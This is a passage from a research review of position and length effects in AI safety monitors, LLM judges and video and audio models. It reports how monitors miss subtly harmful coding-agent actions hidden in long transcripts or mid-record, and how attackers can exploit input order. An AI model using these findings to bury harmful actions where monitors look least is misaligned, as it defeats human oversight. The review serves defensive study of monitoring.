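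### Where filters miss unsafe text

Chen and colleagues also found the "lost in the middle" pattern. At every length, the average detection rate was higher for passages at the two ends than at the three positions in between. In prompts, the gap grew from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 points at about 16,000 words. In responses, it grew from 0.1 to 17.9 points, and the higher rate at the ends came mainly from passages at the beginning.

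At the longest length, detection at the end of a prompt dropped from 55% to 31%. In retrieval tests by Veseli and colleagues, by contrast, accuracy at the end held up even when the text filled the context window. But some filters stopped giving valid answers at the longest length, so the drop may have little to do with position.

With texts of about 8,000 to 16,000 words, three filters had a gap of 38 to 44 points between the ends and the middle, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard were fairly steady. WildGuard and ShieldGemma detected almost nothing at any position, and this floor effect would hide any position bias, just as a ceiling effect can on easy exam questions.

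### Agent transcripts of up to 800,000 tokens and more

*Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) tested monitors on much longer records. The monitors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, with instructions similar to those Anthropic uses for automated monitoring. They read coding-agent transcripts, some of which contained a subtly harmful action. When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before these transcripts, the monitors missed the harmful actions 2 to 30 times more often than without it.

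The padding came only before the harmful transcript, so the harmful action's distance from the end did not change and cannot explain the loss. When the researchers placed a more obvious harmful action at different points in a long transcript, detection was worst in the middle. In another test, they put 500,000 tokens before a subtly harmful transcript and 100,000 after it. A model that answered without extended reasoning detected only 5% of the harmful actions. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also got worse, but by much less.

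More reasoning usually improved detection, which fits the earlier finding that models that reason at length show less position bias in retrieval. However, GPT 5.4 did not benefit from a larger reasoning budget when all the padding came first. Models could also identify the obvious actions when the transcript stopped right after them, so in the long transcripts they probably overlooked these actions rather than failing to recognise them as harmful.

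A ratio such as 30 does not show how many harmful actions a monitor misses. If one monitor's miss rate rises from 1% to 30% and another's rises from 30% to 60%, both rates rise by about 30 percentage points, but the ratios are 30 and 2.

The false-alarm rate is a larger uncertainty. Martin and Roger adjusted each model's instructions until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but they did not measure the rate precisely. They therefore consider comparisons of one model at different lengths more reliable than comparisons between models. Even for one model, part of the change with length could arise because the model flags long transcripts less often, whether or not they are clean.

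Suppose a monitor's suspicion scores for harmless and harmful sessions follow two bell curves of equal width. If it detects 90% of harmful sessions with a 2% false-alarm rate, a higher threshold for flagging sessions that cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would also cut detection to about 68%. The miss rate would roughly triple, from 10% to about 32%, even though the monitor could distinguish the two kinds of session as well as before.

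The padding was also all of one kind, taken from one author's own sessions with a coding agent. Chen and colleagues found that the type of padding can affect detection. In texts of 32,768 words, six filters detected 49% of unsafe passages surrounded by source code and 27% of those surrounded by chat conversations. The gap was smaller in the shortest texts (84% compared with 69%).

The exact rates may not apply to newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. Martin and Roger also tested only harmful actions confined to a short stretch of the transcript. They moved and padded material but did not shuffle log entries, so their results show whether a monitor finds an event, not how it combines several pieces of evidence.

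### Long records and false suspicion

Monitors can also fail by becoming too suspicious. *Paranoid Monitors* reports tests on artificially lengthened transcripts of agents making bank transfers. In transcripts longer than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless sessions higher suspicion scores than harmful ones. Lowering the alarm threshold would not help in that case, because it would add more false alarms than detections.

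This result comes from one task, so it does not show that monitors generally raise more false alarms as records get longer. But it shows why researchers need to report false alarms at every length. If they reported only detection rates, a monitor that flagged every long session would get a perfect score on those sessions despite having no practical value.

AI judges that assess whether an agent completed its task also make more mistakes on long records. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web-agent sessions that experts had labelled as successes or failures. Three judges recognised 84 to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of sessions, but only 18 to 48% among the longest third.

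These sessions grew long during the work, which makes them more realistic than padded ones. However, long sessions may also involve harder tasks or different kinds of mistakes. Ameur and colleagues note that the figures do not show that length alone caused the drop.

### Seven monitors, two patterns

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) varied session length while keeping the important item at the midpoint. Seven monitors had to decide whether an assistant had revealed another customer's data. The assistant gave a value, such as a delivery address, that looked equally plausible whether it belonged to the right customer or someone else. The monitors therefore needed two runs of the same request, with only the other customer's data changed. Their rule was to block the session if the assistant's answer differed between the runs.

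Xu measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless sessions that a monitor approves. Guessing would score 50%. Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B were nearly perfect on short sessions but close to chance on long ones, losing up to 39 points between 2 and 64 turns. The other five monitors stayed about the same or improved by up to 9 points.

The average across all seven monitors declined smoothly as sessions got longer, but no individual monitor followed that curve. Results on short sessions also did not predict which monitors would fail on long ones. Both monitors that failed are older models, and the sessions were synthetic, so the main lesson is to test each monitor at the session lengths it will encounter in use.

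When the monitors saw only one run, their average accuracy was between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. This was inevitable, because one run did not contain the information they needed. Someone who tested only that version might have concluded that length did not affect the monitors.

### Locating an error

When a judge has to name the step where reasoning went wrong, researchers can measure whether it tends to pick a step that is too early or too late. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 mathematics solutions in which human reviewers had approved every step. They replaced one step in each solution, between 30% and 90% of the way through, with a plausible but illogical version. Judges read the whole solution and named the faulty step. The researchers also gave them the original solutions to measure false alarms.

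| Judge | Reported an error | Named the exact step | Average error in position | Reported an error in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 0.82 steps too early | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 0.44 steps too early | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 1.20 steps too early | 40.4% |

All three judges placed the error too early on average. Mittal and Arike suggest that a judge may stop at the first suspicious step instead of reading on to find the real error, much as a satisficing respondent accepts the first adequate option.

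A rough calculation can test this idea. For a typical 13-step solution, o4-mini's false-alarm rate of 40.4% corresponds to about a 4% chance of flagging any given correct step. If the model reads in order and stops at the first step it flags, and the real error is in step 8, it would stop too early about 24% of the time. Its average error would be about 1.0 step, close to the observed 1.20. The same calculation gives average errors of about 1.5 steps for GPT-4.1 and 1.3 for DeepSeek-V3.1, well above the observed values. Stopping at the first suspicious step therefore fits o4-mini better than the other two.

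Some of the bias may also come from where the researchers placed the errors. In a 14-step solution, they replaced a step between 5 and 12, which averages 8.5, while a random guess would average 7.5. If the judges guessed at random whenever they named the wrong step, their answers overall would be about 0.3 to 0.4 steps too early on average. That could account for most of DeepSeek-V3.1's bias, but only part of the other two judges'.

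In another test, the judges received each solution only up to the altered step and assessed whether that step followed from the earlier ones. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini detected the error more often when it came later in the solution, while DeepSeek-V3.1's detection rate hardly changed. The altered step always came last in the input, so its distance from the end cannot explain the improvement. Having more earlier steps to check it against may have helped the two models.

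### First, critical and last failures

Each altered solution contains one planted error, but an agent can make many mistakes in a single session and recover from some of them. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the first, last, and critical failures. The critical failure is the earliest one the agent never recovers from. They marked these failures by hand in 170 failed sessions.

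In one session, a web-browsing agent failed at its part of the task, and the system recovered by using a file-reading agent instead. Later, the system made up information about a file and did not recover. An earlier benchmark had labeled the web-browsing failure as decisive, but Barke and colleagues chose the invented file information. A judge that named the web-browsing failure would be correct by the earlier labels and too early by the newer ones. An apparent primacy effect could therefore come from a disagreement about which failure the judge should find.

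GPT-5 located the critical failure with very different success across four sets of sessions.

| Sessions | Median length in steps | Exact step found | Average distance from the correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 0.3 steps |
| Mixed tasks from earlier benchmarks | 10 | 51.9% | 2.0 steps |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 22.5 steps |
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 5.4 steps |

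Accuracy was lower in the sets with longer sessions, but the sets also differ in tasks and agents. Random guessing would also find the right step about a third of the time in a 3-step session, but only 3% of the time in a 36-step session. The distances do not show whether GPT-5 chose a step too early or too late.

Barke and colleagues also built a system that gives the judge additional help, such as a list of the rules the agent broke at each step. This raised the share of exact answers by 2 to 13 percentage points, depending on the sessions. However, the list could also draw the judge's attention to a late symptom of an earlier mistake. In one session, an agent wrongly assumed it had downloaded a PDF and planned its work around it, but the judge blamed a safety block at step 51 that resulted from this mistake. A judge can therefore be drawn to later steps as well as earlier ones, depending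 on which events stand out.

### When the evidence is spread over several turns

A monitor may also miss a problem because spotting it requires connecting parts of a conversation that each look harmless alone. Suppose a customer puts a milk-based drink in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy, and then asks to confirm the order. A polite confirmation is a mistake only because of the drink and the allergy. Moving the confirmation to a more favourable position would not help a judge that never compared it with the earlier turns.

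*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied problems of this kind in a food-ordering agent already in commercial use. An AI judge scored each test conversation, and an automated gate decided whether it passed. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the gate caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers found 23 separate defects, and the gate caught none.

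The judge was better at catching problems visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. It tended to miss problems that involved the contents of the cart, an earlier proposal, or a confirmation several turns later. The conversations had only five to nine user turns, so the kind of length that Martin and Roger tested is very unlikely to explain these misses.

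However, most of the gate's errors had a simpler cause. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate did not fail any of them. Its decisions depended only on technical failures and a few fixed checks, not on the judge's quality scores. The scoring form also had no category for errors in the cart or the confirmation process, and the judge recorded 113 of 114 notes about such errors under "brand voice". Someone who looked only at the gate's decisions would have wrongly concluded that the judge had missed the suspected bugs.

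The reference labels are also imperfect. Two people independently reviewed 80 of the conversations, and one found 15 defects while the other found 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect. Human review can therefore underestimate how many defects a judge misses. Zhang and colleagues also did not break down the judge's misses by position, so their study cannot show whether the judge favoured earlier or later turns.

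Incomplete instructions can make monitors miss errors even in very short records. In Xu's two-line exchanges, some assistants gave an obviously wrong kind of value, such as a blood type instead of a delivery address. Seven monitors had an average balanced accuracy of 58.9% on these cases. Telling them to check whether the value suited the question raised the average to 83.8%.

A test of position needs a short version of each case to show that the monitor can recognise the problem at all. If the evidence is spread over two turns, experimenters can also run two further tests. In the first, they move both turns through the record while keeping them the same distance apart, and a drop in detection would suggest an effect of position. In the second, they vary the distance between the turns, and a drop would suggest that the monitor has difficulty connecting them.

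## Tests on video and audio

A video model usually receives only a small part of the footage, so an event can be missing from its input entirely, whereas a monitor that reads a text log receives every entry, even if it overlooks some.

### From footage to tokens

A video model starts with still frames taken from the footage, often one per second. An encoder turns each frame into a set of tokens, which the language model processes in chronological order together with any text. InternVL3, for example, uses 256 tokens per frame, so an hour of footage at one frame per second would take about 920,000 tokens. Many models cannot handle that much, so testers set a maximum number of frames and spread them evenly over the video.

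A model limited to 64 frames gets one frame for every 56 seconds of an hour-long video. A two-second event has a 2 in 56 chance, or about 4%, of appearing in at least one frame. *NeMo* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on finding short clips in longer videos, with different frame limits for different models. The table shows what four of those limits would mean for a one-hour video.

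| Model | Maximum frames | Time between frames | Chance of sampling a two-second event |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 56 seconds | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 160 | 23 seconds | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 768 | 4.7 seconds | 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3,600 | 1 second | 100% |

GPT-4o located 68% of the clips in videos shorter than two and a half minutes, but only 3% in videos longer than 15 minutes. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 70% to 60%. The long videos averaged about half an hour, so GPT-4o received only one frame every 11 seconds. The clips lasted about 3.3 seconds, so it received no frame from roughly 70% of them. But more frames do not guarantee a better result, since Qwen-VL-Max received twice as many as GPT-4o in the long videos and located only 1% of the clips.

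Sampling frames at even intervals gives an event the same chance of being sampled wherever it occurs, so sampling does not cause an order effect by itself. But moving an event by a few seconds can put it between two sampled frames, so a test of position has to control how many sampled frames show the event.

### Memory in live video

A model can't sample frames evenly across a live video because the video has no known end. It has to process footage as it arrives and choose what to keep before it receives a question. *EGOSTREAM* (Forte, Lando and Furnari, 2026) compared several ways of doing this within a limit of 9,804 tokens, or about 38 frames at InternVL3's rate. A sliding window drops the oldest material, pruning deletes some tokens, merging combines tokens, and offloading moves older material out of active memory.

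A sliding window produces an extreme recency effect, because anything older than the window has no influence on the answer. *MemInStream* (2026) tested JoyAI-VL-Interaction, which has a limited window of recent video, with and without an added memory. The memory raised its accuracy from 28.6% to 43.9% on questions about things that change over time, and from 31.8% to 41.0% on questions about past episodes.

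Pruning can introduce its own position bias. *HIPPO* (2026) found that when a system chooses which video tokens to keep based on how much attention they receive, the choice depends strongly on position in every model tested. As with attention sinks in text, a token can receive attention because of its position, even if it matters little.

Forte and colleagues asked the same questions after delays ranging from zero to more than eight hours. They repeated a question only while its original answer remained true, since the answer to "Is the glass full?" changes once someone drinks from it. Memory methods with similar overall accuracy had different strengths. Pruning preserved fine details and the order of events better than merging did, and offloading helped most after very long delays. The best methods that kept everything in active memory scored about 45%, compared with 25% for guessing.

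In *EgoProbe*, Pang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested models on first-person video with delays of up to 138 hours and found that accuracy was particularly low after the longest delays. Longer delays also meant more footage, so these tests do not separate the effect of an event's age from the effect of the amount of material that followed it. They also tested whether models confuse similar events. For example, someone might put a phone in a cabinet, open a parcel, and later leave the phone on a counter and then on a desk. When asked where the phone was before the parcel was opened, models often chose a place where it had been at another time.

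### The same clip at ten positions

*Video-LevelGauge* (Xia, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of position effects in recorded video. It tested 27 models, 6 of them commercial, by placing a short probe clip among nine other videos of the same type. The combined videos averaged 7.2 minutes, and the probe appeared at each of ten positions. The probe always contributed six frames, so sampling could not explain any difference between positions. The models answered 1,177 multiple-choice questions about details such as visible text, the number of objects, or what a person was doing.

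The researchers divided a model's accuracy with the probe at each position by its accuracy on the probes alone. A model that scores 80% on the probes alone and 72% with the probe at position four has a relative score of 90% at that position. The average over the ten positions measures how much the surrounding footage lowers accuracy overall, and the range between the best and worst positions measures how much the position matters. The researchers also calculated the variance between positions, then fitted curves to sort the models into five groups: stable, better near the start, better near the end, U-shaped, and irregular.

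| Model | Accuracy on the probe alone | Average relative score | Range between positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 98.1% | 2.9 points |
| GLM-4.5V, with reasoning | 79.9% | 97.8% | 2.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.3% | 96.1% | 3.3 points |
| VideoRefer-7B | 77.4% | 80.2% | 5.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.2% | 89.6% | 12.4 points |
| NVILA-8B | 64.5% | 79.1% | 13.9 points |

VideoRefer lost about a fifth of its accuracy when other footage surrounded the probe, but the loss was similar at every position. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost less on average, but its accuracy followed a clear U-shape across positions. The gap between its best and worst positions corresponds to about 8 percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

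Gemini 2.5 Pro had the least bias on a measure that combined the average, range and variance. The small ranges of the best models may be mostly noise, because ten measurements would differ somewhat even without bias. If the 1,177 answers at each position were independent, chance alone would give GPT-4o a range of 4 to 5 points. The range expected by chance is lower than that because every position had the same questions, but a range of 3 points is still weak evidence of position bias.

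Larger models usually had less bias. The range fell from 12.4 to 9.1 points between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and from 6.3 to 3.7 between the same sizes of LLaVA-Video. InternVL3 was a partial exception, as its 9-billion version had a smaller range than its 78-billion one. MiMo-VL's range fell from 8.0 to 5.8 points when it reasoned before answering. Increasing the probe from two frames to eight raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the probe alone from 60% to 73%, but the range stayed at about 11 points.

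Longer videos tended to strengthen the bias. As length increased, three models went from favouring the start to favouring both the start and the end (a U-shape), and then to favouring the end. Veseli and colleagues found a similar shift when text filled more of the context window. The bias was most severe when the surrounding material included text as well as video, which matters for a monitor that receives camera footage together with written reports.

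*VidLaDA* (2026) found that models with a causal mask show a U-shape in natural videos too. A model that processes video in both directions was almost equally accurate at all positions. This fits the theory that the mask contributes to position bias. But the models may also differ in other ways, and the study grouped existing events by position instead of moving them.

### Early events and early answers

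*VideoVista-CulturalLingo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 75 pairs of videos of similar length. The models had to identify when an event happened, which was in the first half of one video in each pair and in the second half of the other. All but Gemini 2.0 Flash were clearly more accurate on the early events.

The two videos in a pair showed different events, so the late ones could have been harder to recognise. The sample is also small. With 75 videos in each group and accuracy near 50%, the groups' accuracy has to differ by about 16 percentage points for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance.

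A model that tends to answer with early times would produce the same result, and it can learn this tendency from its training data. *TIME* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Otani and colleagues that in many datasets used for locating moments in video, events occur mostly near the beginning. Suppose 60% of the events in a training set fall in the first third of the video. A model that ignores the video and always answers "the first third" will be right 60% of the time, both in training and on test questions from the same source. If the test events are spread evenly, its overall accuracy drops to 33%, but it still gets every early event right. To avoid teaching this shortcut, Wang, Liu and colleagues gave their training set roughly equal numbers of events at the start, middle and end.

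The retriever experiment described earlier showed that the position of relevant material in training can set the direction of a bias. For the 75 video pairs, the researchers suggest training data only as a possible cause, along with difficulty with long inputs.

Hu and colleagues ran a stricter test, moving a clip to a different position in the same video. They tested two sizes of Time-R1, a model trained to locate events, on videos of 2.5 to 15 minutes. A clip counted as found if the overlap between the model's interval and the true one was at least 70% of the time covered by either or both. The clips lasted only about three seconds, so a vague guess that the clip came early would rarely succeed. The table shows how often the larger model, Time-R1-7B, found clips of an object or a scene before and after the move.

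| Clip moved from | Objects, before | Objects, after | Scenes, before | Scenes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning to middle | 12.9% | 6.1% | 17.5% | 6.2% |
| Middle to beginning | 13.3% | 25.0% | 22.1% | 39.7% |
| End to middle | 11.8% | 23.5% | 10.3% | 28.2% |
| End to beginning | 0% | 22.2% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Beginning to end | 1.9% | 2.8% | 1.1% | 2.1% |

Accuracy rose when a clip was moved earlier and fell when it was moved from the beginning to the middle. Time-R1 received one frame per second for nearly the full length of the videos, so frame sampling does not explain the difference. Overall accuracy hardly changed, rising from 8.0% to 8.5% for objects and from 11.9% to 12.9% for scenes, because the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

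Some rows are less informative than they look. The percentages for clips moved from the end to the beginning are all multiples of one-ninth, so each of those groups may contain as few as nine clips. For clips moved from the beginning to the end, the model found only 1 to 2% in their original position, which left almost no room for a decline.

Not all models show the early advantage. In videos longer than 15 minutes, Qwen2.5-VL did best with clips in the first third and GPT-4o with clips in the last third, although both located very few clips in any third. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 59% and 61% in every third. However, the comparison used different clips in each third.

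### Sounds at five positions

A model can also notice an event but give the wrong time for it. In *Not in Sync*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an audio model that summarised a recording correctly but misplaced the events by several seconds. They placed sounds at five positions in clips of 10 to 60 seconds and asked two models when each sound began. The table shows the average error in seconds for the longest clips. The last row gives the calculated error for a model that picks a time at random.

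| Model | Start | Second | Middle | Fourth | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 23.9 | 19.0 | 14.7 | 19.8 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 9.1 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 18.8 | 22.9 |
| Random answers | 24.8 | 17.6 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 24.8 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that Voxtral has a U-shaped bias, with larger errors for events near the start or end of a clip than for events in the middle. Random answers also produce this pattern, because a guess can be further off when the event is near either end. In 60-second clips, Voxtral was no more accurate than random answers would be. In 10-second clips it was much more accurate than random, with errors of 1.7 seconds at the start, 0.4 in the middle and 1.4 at the end, so the U-shape there is better evidence of a real position effect.

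Qwen2-Audio made its largest errors on late sounds in 10-second and 60-second clips, but on sounds at the start in 20-second clips. The pattern of errors therefore depends on the length of the recording as well as on the model.

The audio experiment measured errors in timing, not which evidence or option counted for more, so these results are not comparable with people's tendency to favour early options in lists they read and late options in lists they hear. *Hearing the Order* (2025) studies a closer equivalent, position bias in audio models, including the order of the answer options. Timing errors still matter when the order of events is itself evidence, for example if a monitor has to establish whether someone opened a door before or after an alarm sounded.

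### Watching without a question

Nearly all of this evidence comes from question answering, in which the question tells the model what to look for. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) instead examines whether the order of several videos affects how evenly the summaries cover them. But in both tasks, the model responds after the footage has ended. A model that monitors a security camera feed or a robot has to notice events nobody has asked about and decide as they happen whether to raise an alarm.

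*Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (2026) found that models detected far more anomalies in surveillance footage when the prompt listed the kinds to look for. Longer clips generally helped a little, but the effect was not significant and varied between datasets. *ESOM* (2026) points out that most anomaly detectors built on multimodal language models do not account for the need to use only past footage and keep up with the camera in live surveillance. Speed was also a problem in *EGOSTREAM*, where every method that kept its memory in active storage needed more than a second per frame.

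None of these 2026 studies reports moving a safety-relevant event, such as a theft or a collision with a robot, to different times in the same footage. *Video-LevelGauge* includes 49 surveillance videos, but its questions are about visible details, not whether something requires an alarm. It is therefore unknown whether a model that watches continuously misses more incidents late in a shift, or whether hours of uneventful footage change how often it raises false alarms.

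Expectations about what normally happens could add to the problem. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reversed, cut or rearranged footage, such as a cooking video in which someone serves the food before cooking it. Models often described the usual sequence instead of the one in the video. Measurements inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed that some information never appeared in the model's internal representation, while other information was present after the vision encoder but no longer recoverable in the late layers of the language model. More frames or a better memory might help with missing information, but would not necessarily stop a model from overriding what it had already encoded.

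To test continuous watching directly, researchers could insert the same incident at different hours of a long recording and note whether and when the model raises an alarm without being asked a question. Running the model on the same recording without the incident would show the false-alarm rate. To test how the model weighs evidence as well, researchers could add a second scene that changes the meaning of the first. For example, one scene could show a person taking a laptop, and the other could show the owner lending it to them. If each scene has a timestamp, the model's final assessment should be the same whichever scene it receives first.

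## Trials of remedies in AI systems

Counterbalancing the order of questions in a survey corrects the average but not individual answers. A model can judge the same case afresh with the evidence in every order, so counterbalancing can also correct a single verdict, though this requires extra runs.

### Swapping and averaging

The simplest version averages the estimates from two orders. The monitor in the earlier example put the chance of wrongdoing at 70% or 50%, depending on where the line about a copied file appeared. These are 3.7 and 0 decibans, which average to 1.8 decibans, or 60%. If position raises the estimate in one order by as much as it lowers it in the other, the average is what the monitor's estimate would be without the order effect. Averaging doesn't remove any error that both orders share.

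Averaging estimates across runs works well when order changes how a monitor weighs evidence or which option a judge favours, but poorly when the monitor misses evidence in some runs. If a monitor estimates 90% when it notices a copied file and 5% when it overlooks the file, averaging the log-odds gives 41%. That is below an alarm threshold of 50%, even though the monitor noticed the file once. A developer who worries mainly about missed events should act on the highest estimate and accept more false alarms.

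A judge that only names a winner gives no probabilities to average, so the usual rule is to keep the winner if it is the same in both orders and otherwise record a tie. Soumik (2026) tested this rule on five judges in *Judging the Judges*, which shares its title with the earlier study by Shi and colleagues. The test used two benchmarks: 400 pairs of chatbot answers with people's preferences from MT-Bench, and 200 pairs from LLMBar in which one answer is clearly better and the other has only superficial appeal. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human labels.

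| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

Swapping doubled the cost and brought small gains on MT-Bench, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant. Every judge did worse on LLMBar.

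Much of the loss on LLMBar probably comes from the scoring. No pair in that benchmark is a tie, so a tie always counts as wrong. When a judge picks a different winner in each order, the rule records a tie, whereas a single run would have been right about half the time. GPT-4o's loss of 11 points is therefore consistent with it changing its winner on about 22% of the pairs. The rule discarded some correct verdicts, but it also marked the pairs on which the judge was unreliable, which the score does not reflect.

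Soumik also had the judges reason step by step and score five criteria before naming a winner, again in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4's ties on MT-Bench fell from 32.8% to 12.5% of pairs, and its agreement with people rose to 69.5%, at about 1.5 cents per comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement for about a tenth of a cent. But the same procedure lowered Llama's score on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%. Claude did best on LLMBar, at 87.0%, when it reasoned step by step in a single order, so a second run is not always worth the money.

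### Three or more options

With more options, the number of possible orders grows too fast to try them all. A judge that grades a text from 1 to 5 is in effect choosing from a list of five descriptions, which can appear in 120 orders. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) used ten of these orders in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*: the five rotations of the list and the five rotations of its reverse, so that each score appears twice in each position.

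Putting every score in every position equally often also exposed the bias, since a judge without position bias should then choose each position about 20% of the time. When Gemma-3-27B graded summaries of news articles, it chose the first position 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, and GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions about equally often.

Xu and colleagues then measured how much averaging over several orders improved the correlation with human ratings, compared with a single run in the standard order. They counted the improvement from all ten orders as 100%.

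| Runs | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|
| Standard order, once | 0% |
| Standard order, ten times | 8% |
| Three balanced orders | 70% |
| Five balanced orders | 87% |
| Ten balanced orders | 100% |

Repeating the same order barely helped, because the judges ran at temperature 0 and mostly gave the same answer each time. Three different orders gave most of the benefit of ten with less than a third of the computation. Random orders did about as well as the balanced set, so a developer does not need to balance the orders exactly. The improvement was less certain, since ten balanced orders beat ten runs of the standard order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly with judges that had a strong bias.

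For audio, *Hearing the Order* found that a similar majority vote over rotated orders was more accurate than using a single order, and that a vote over all orders was more accurate still.

Changing the instructions is less expensive but also less effective. Xu and colleagues told judges to ignore the order of the scores, which reduced the strength of the bias by only 1%. Asking for a step-by-step check reduced it by 8%. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by 34%, the best result for a single run. Guo and Vosoughi (2025), in *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models*, also found that the effects of prompts, reasoning and training varied. One of their suggestions is to put crucial information at the beginning of the prompt. Someone writing a question can do this, but a monitor's developer can't, because they don't know in advance which line of a log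 will be crucial.

### When the orders disagree

As with the census questions, averaging can make a judge with no preference look like one that has found two answers equal. It can also make a small preference seem more general than it is. Suppose a judge consistently prefers system A in 10% of the pairs and picks the first answer in the other 90%. Over both orders, system A wins 55% of the time. A reader might conclude that A is slightly better in general, when the judge's choice depended only on order in 90% of the pairs.

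An averaged result should come with the share of pairs that had a consistent winner. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* reports that judges named a consistent winner in 37 to 73% of comparisons when they wrote an analysis first and had to choose. Letting them answer "equal" reduced their reversals but left far fewer consistent winners. With both remedies in place, the typical rate of disagreement was 43% for how informative the summaries were and 4% for how fluent they were. Someone using these judges could accept most of their verdicts on fluency and have a person judge how informative the summaries are.

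Sending disputed cases to a person or a stronger model keeps the information that averaging throws away. This especially suits a security gate, which can already ask the user. In Bounite and Iklassov's experiment, asking the user about every file on which Qwen3.8-27B's decision changed would have meant asking about at least 17% of the files, after running the model eleven times on each. If the gate draws the orders at random, it also prevents an attacker from choosing a favourable one.

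When a judge is inaccurate, agreement between the two orders is weak evidence that its verdict is correct. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested judges on pairs of answers with a known correct choice, showing each pair in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B was right in 54.4% of its verdicts overall and, according to the published rates, in about 54.0% of the pairs where both orders gave the same winner, so agreement did not make a correct verdict more likely. A 70-billion-parameter judge that the researchers had trained was right in 72.6% of verdicts overall and about 78% where the orders agreed. Escalating the 22% of pairs on which this judge changed its winner would leave a more accurate set of verdicts, but more than a fifth of them would still be wrong.

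### What can change places in a log

The entries in an agent's log can't be freely reordered, because permission given before a deletion means something different from permission given after it. Several other parts of a monitor's input can still be reordered.

Independent files are the clearest case of evidence that can be reordered. A gate can receive the policy, the ticket and the access list in any order. If each log has timestamps, a monitor can also receive logs from different machines in different orders, while the entries within each log stay in sequence.

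Scores can also depend on the order of the items in a scoring form. Xu and colleagues had judges score four or six qualities of a text in one answer and changed only the order of the qualities. The order significantly affected the scores in 58 of 60 tests. In the most extreme case, moving a quality changed its average score by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. A monitor that scores deception, data theft and sabotage in one answer could have the same problem, so its form also needs to be run with the items in several orders.

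If a monitor scores several sessions in a single prompt, their order may affect the scores, since a mildly odd session could look harmless right after an alarming one. Rotating their order spreads this effect evenly among them. Scoring each session in its own prompt removes the effect, but the monitor has to read the instructions again for every session.

Putting everything in one standard order hides the order effect without removing it. If a program sorted the files by name, for example, the monitor would give the same verdict each time they were submitted. Sorting by name may also help an attacker who can choose a file's name. In Agent Security Bench, sorting the tools by name helped the attacker against one of the agents.

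### A counterbalanced test of a monitor

Developers who build their own trial records can also vary where a known event appears. Suppose they want to know whether a monitor misses events in some parts of a long session. They choose four types of event (A, B, C and D), four positions and four harmless sessions of equal length. They then use a Latin square to assign one type of event to each combination of session and position.

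| Session | Near the start | One-third through | Two-thirds through | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | D | A | B | C |

Each cell is a separate trial with a single event, so the square needs 16 trials instead of the 64 in a full design. Every type of event occurs once in each position and once in each session. If the monitor detects fewer events in the second column than in the fourth, harder events or longer sessions in the second column cannot be the reason.

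The monitor should also read a version of each session with a harmless look-alike in the same place, such as reading a public file instead of a credentials file. Without these controls, a monitor that flags everything would appear to have no position bias. The developers can record the monitor's stated probability instead of an alarm to find out how position affects the weight it gives an event, and not only whether it notices the event.

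One square is far too small to give a reliable rate. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% between two positions would take roughly 200 trials per position, or 50 squares with fresh sessions. The square also assumes that position affects all types of event similarly. If the monitor misses only type B in the middle, the column averages will show a small dip that appears to apply to every type. Developers who suspect this should run all 64 combinations.

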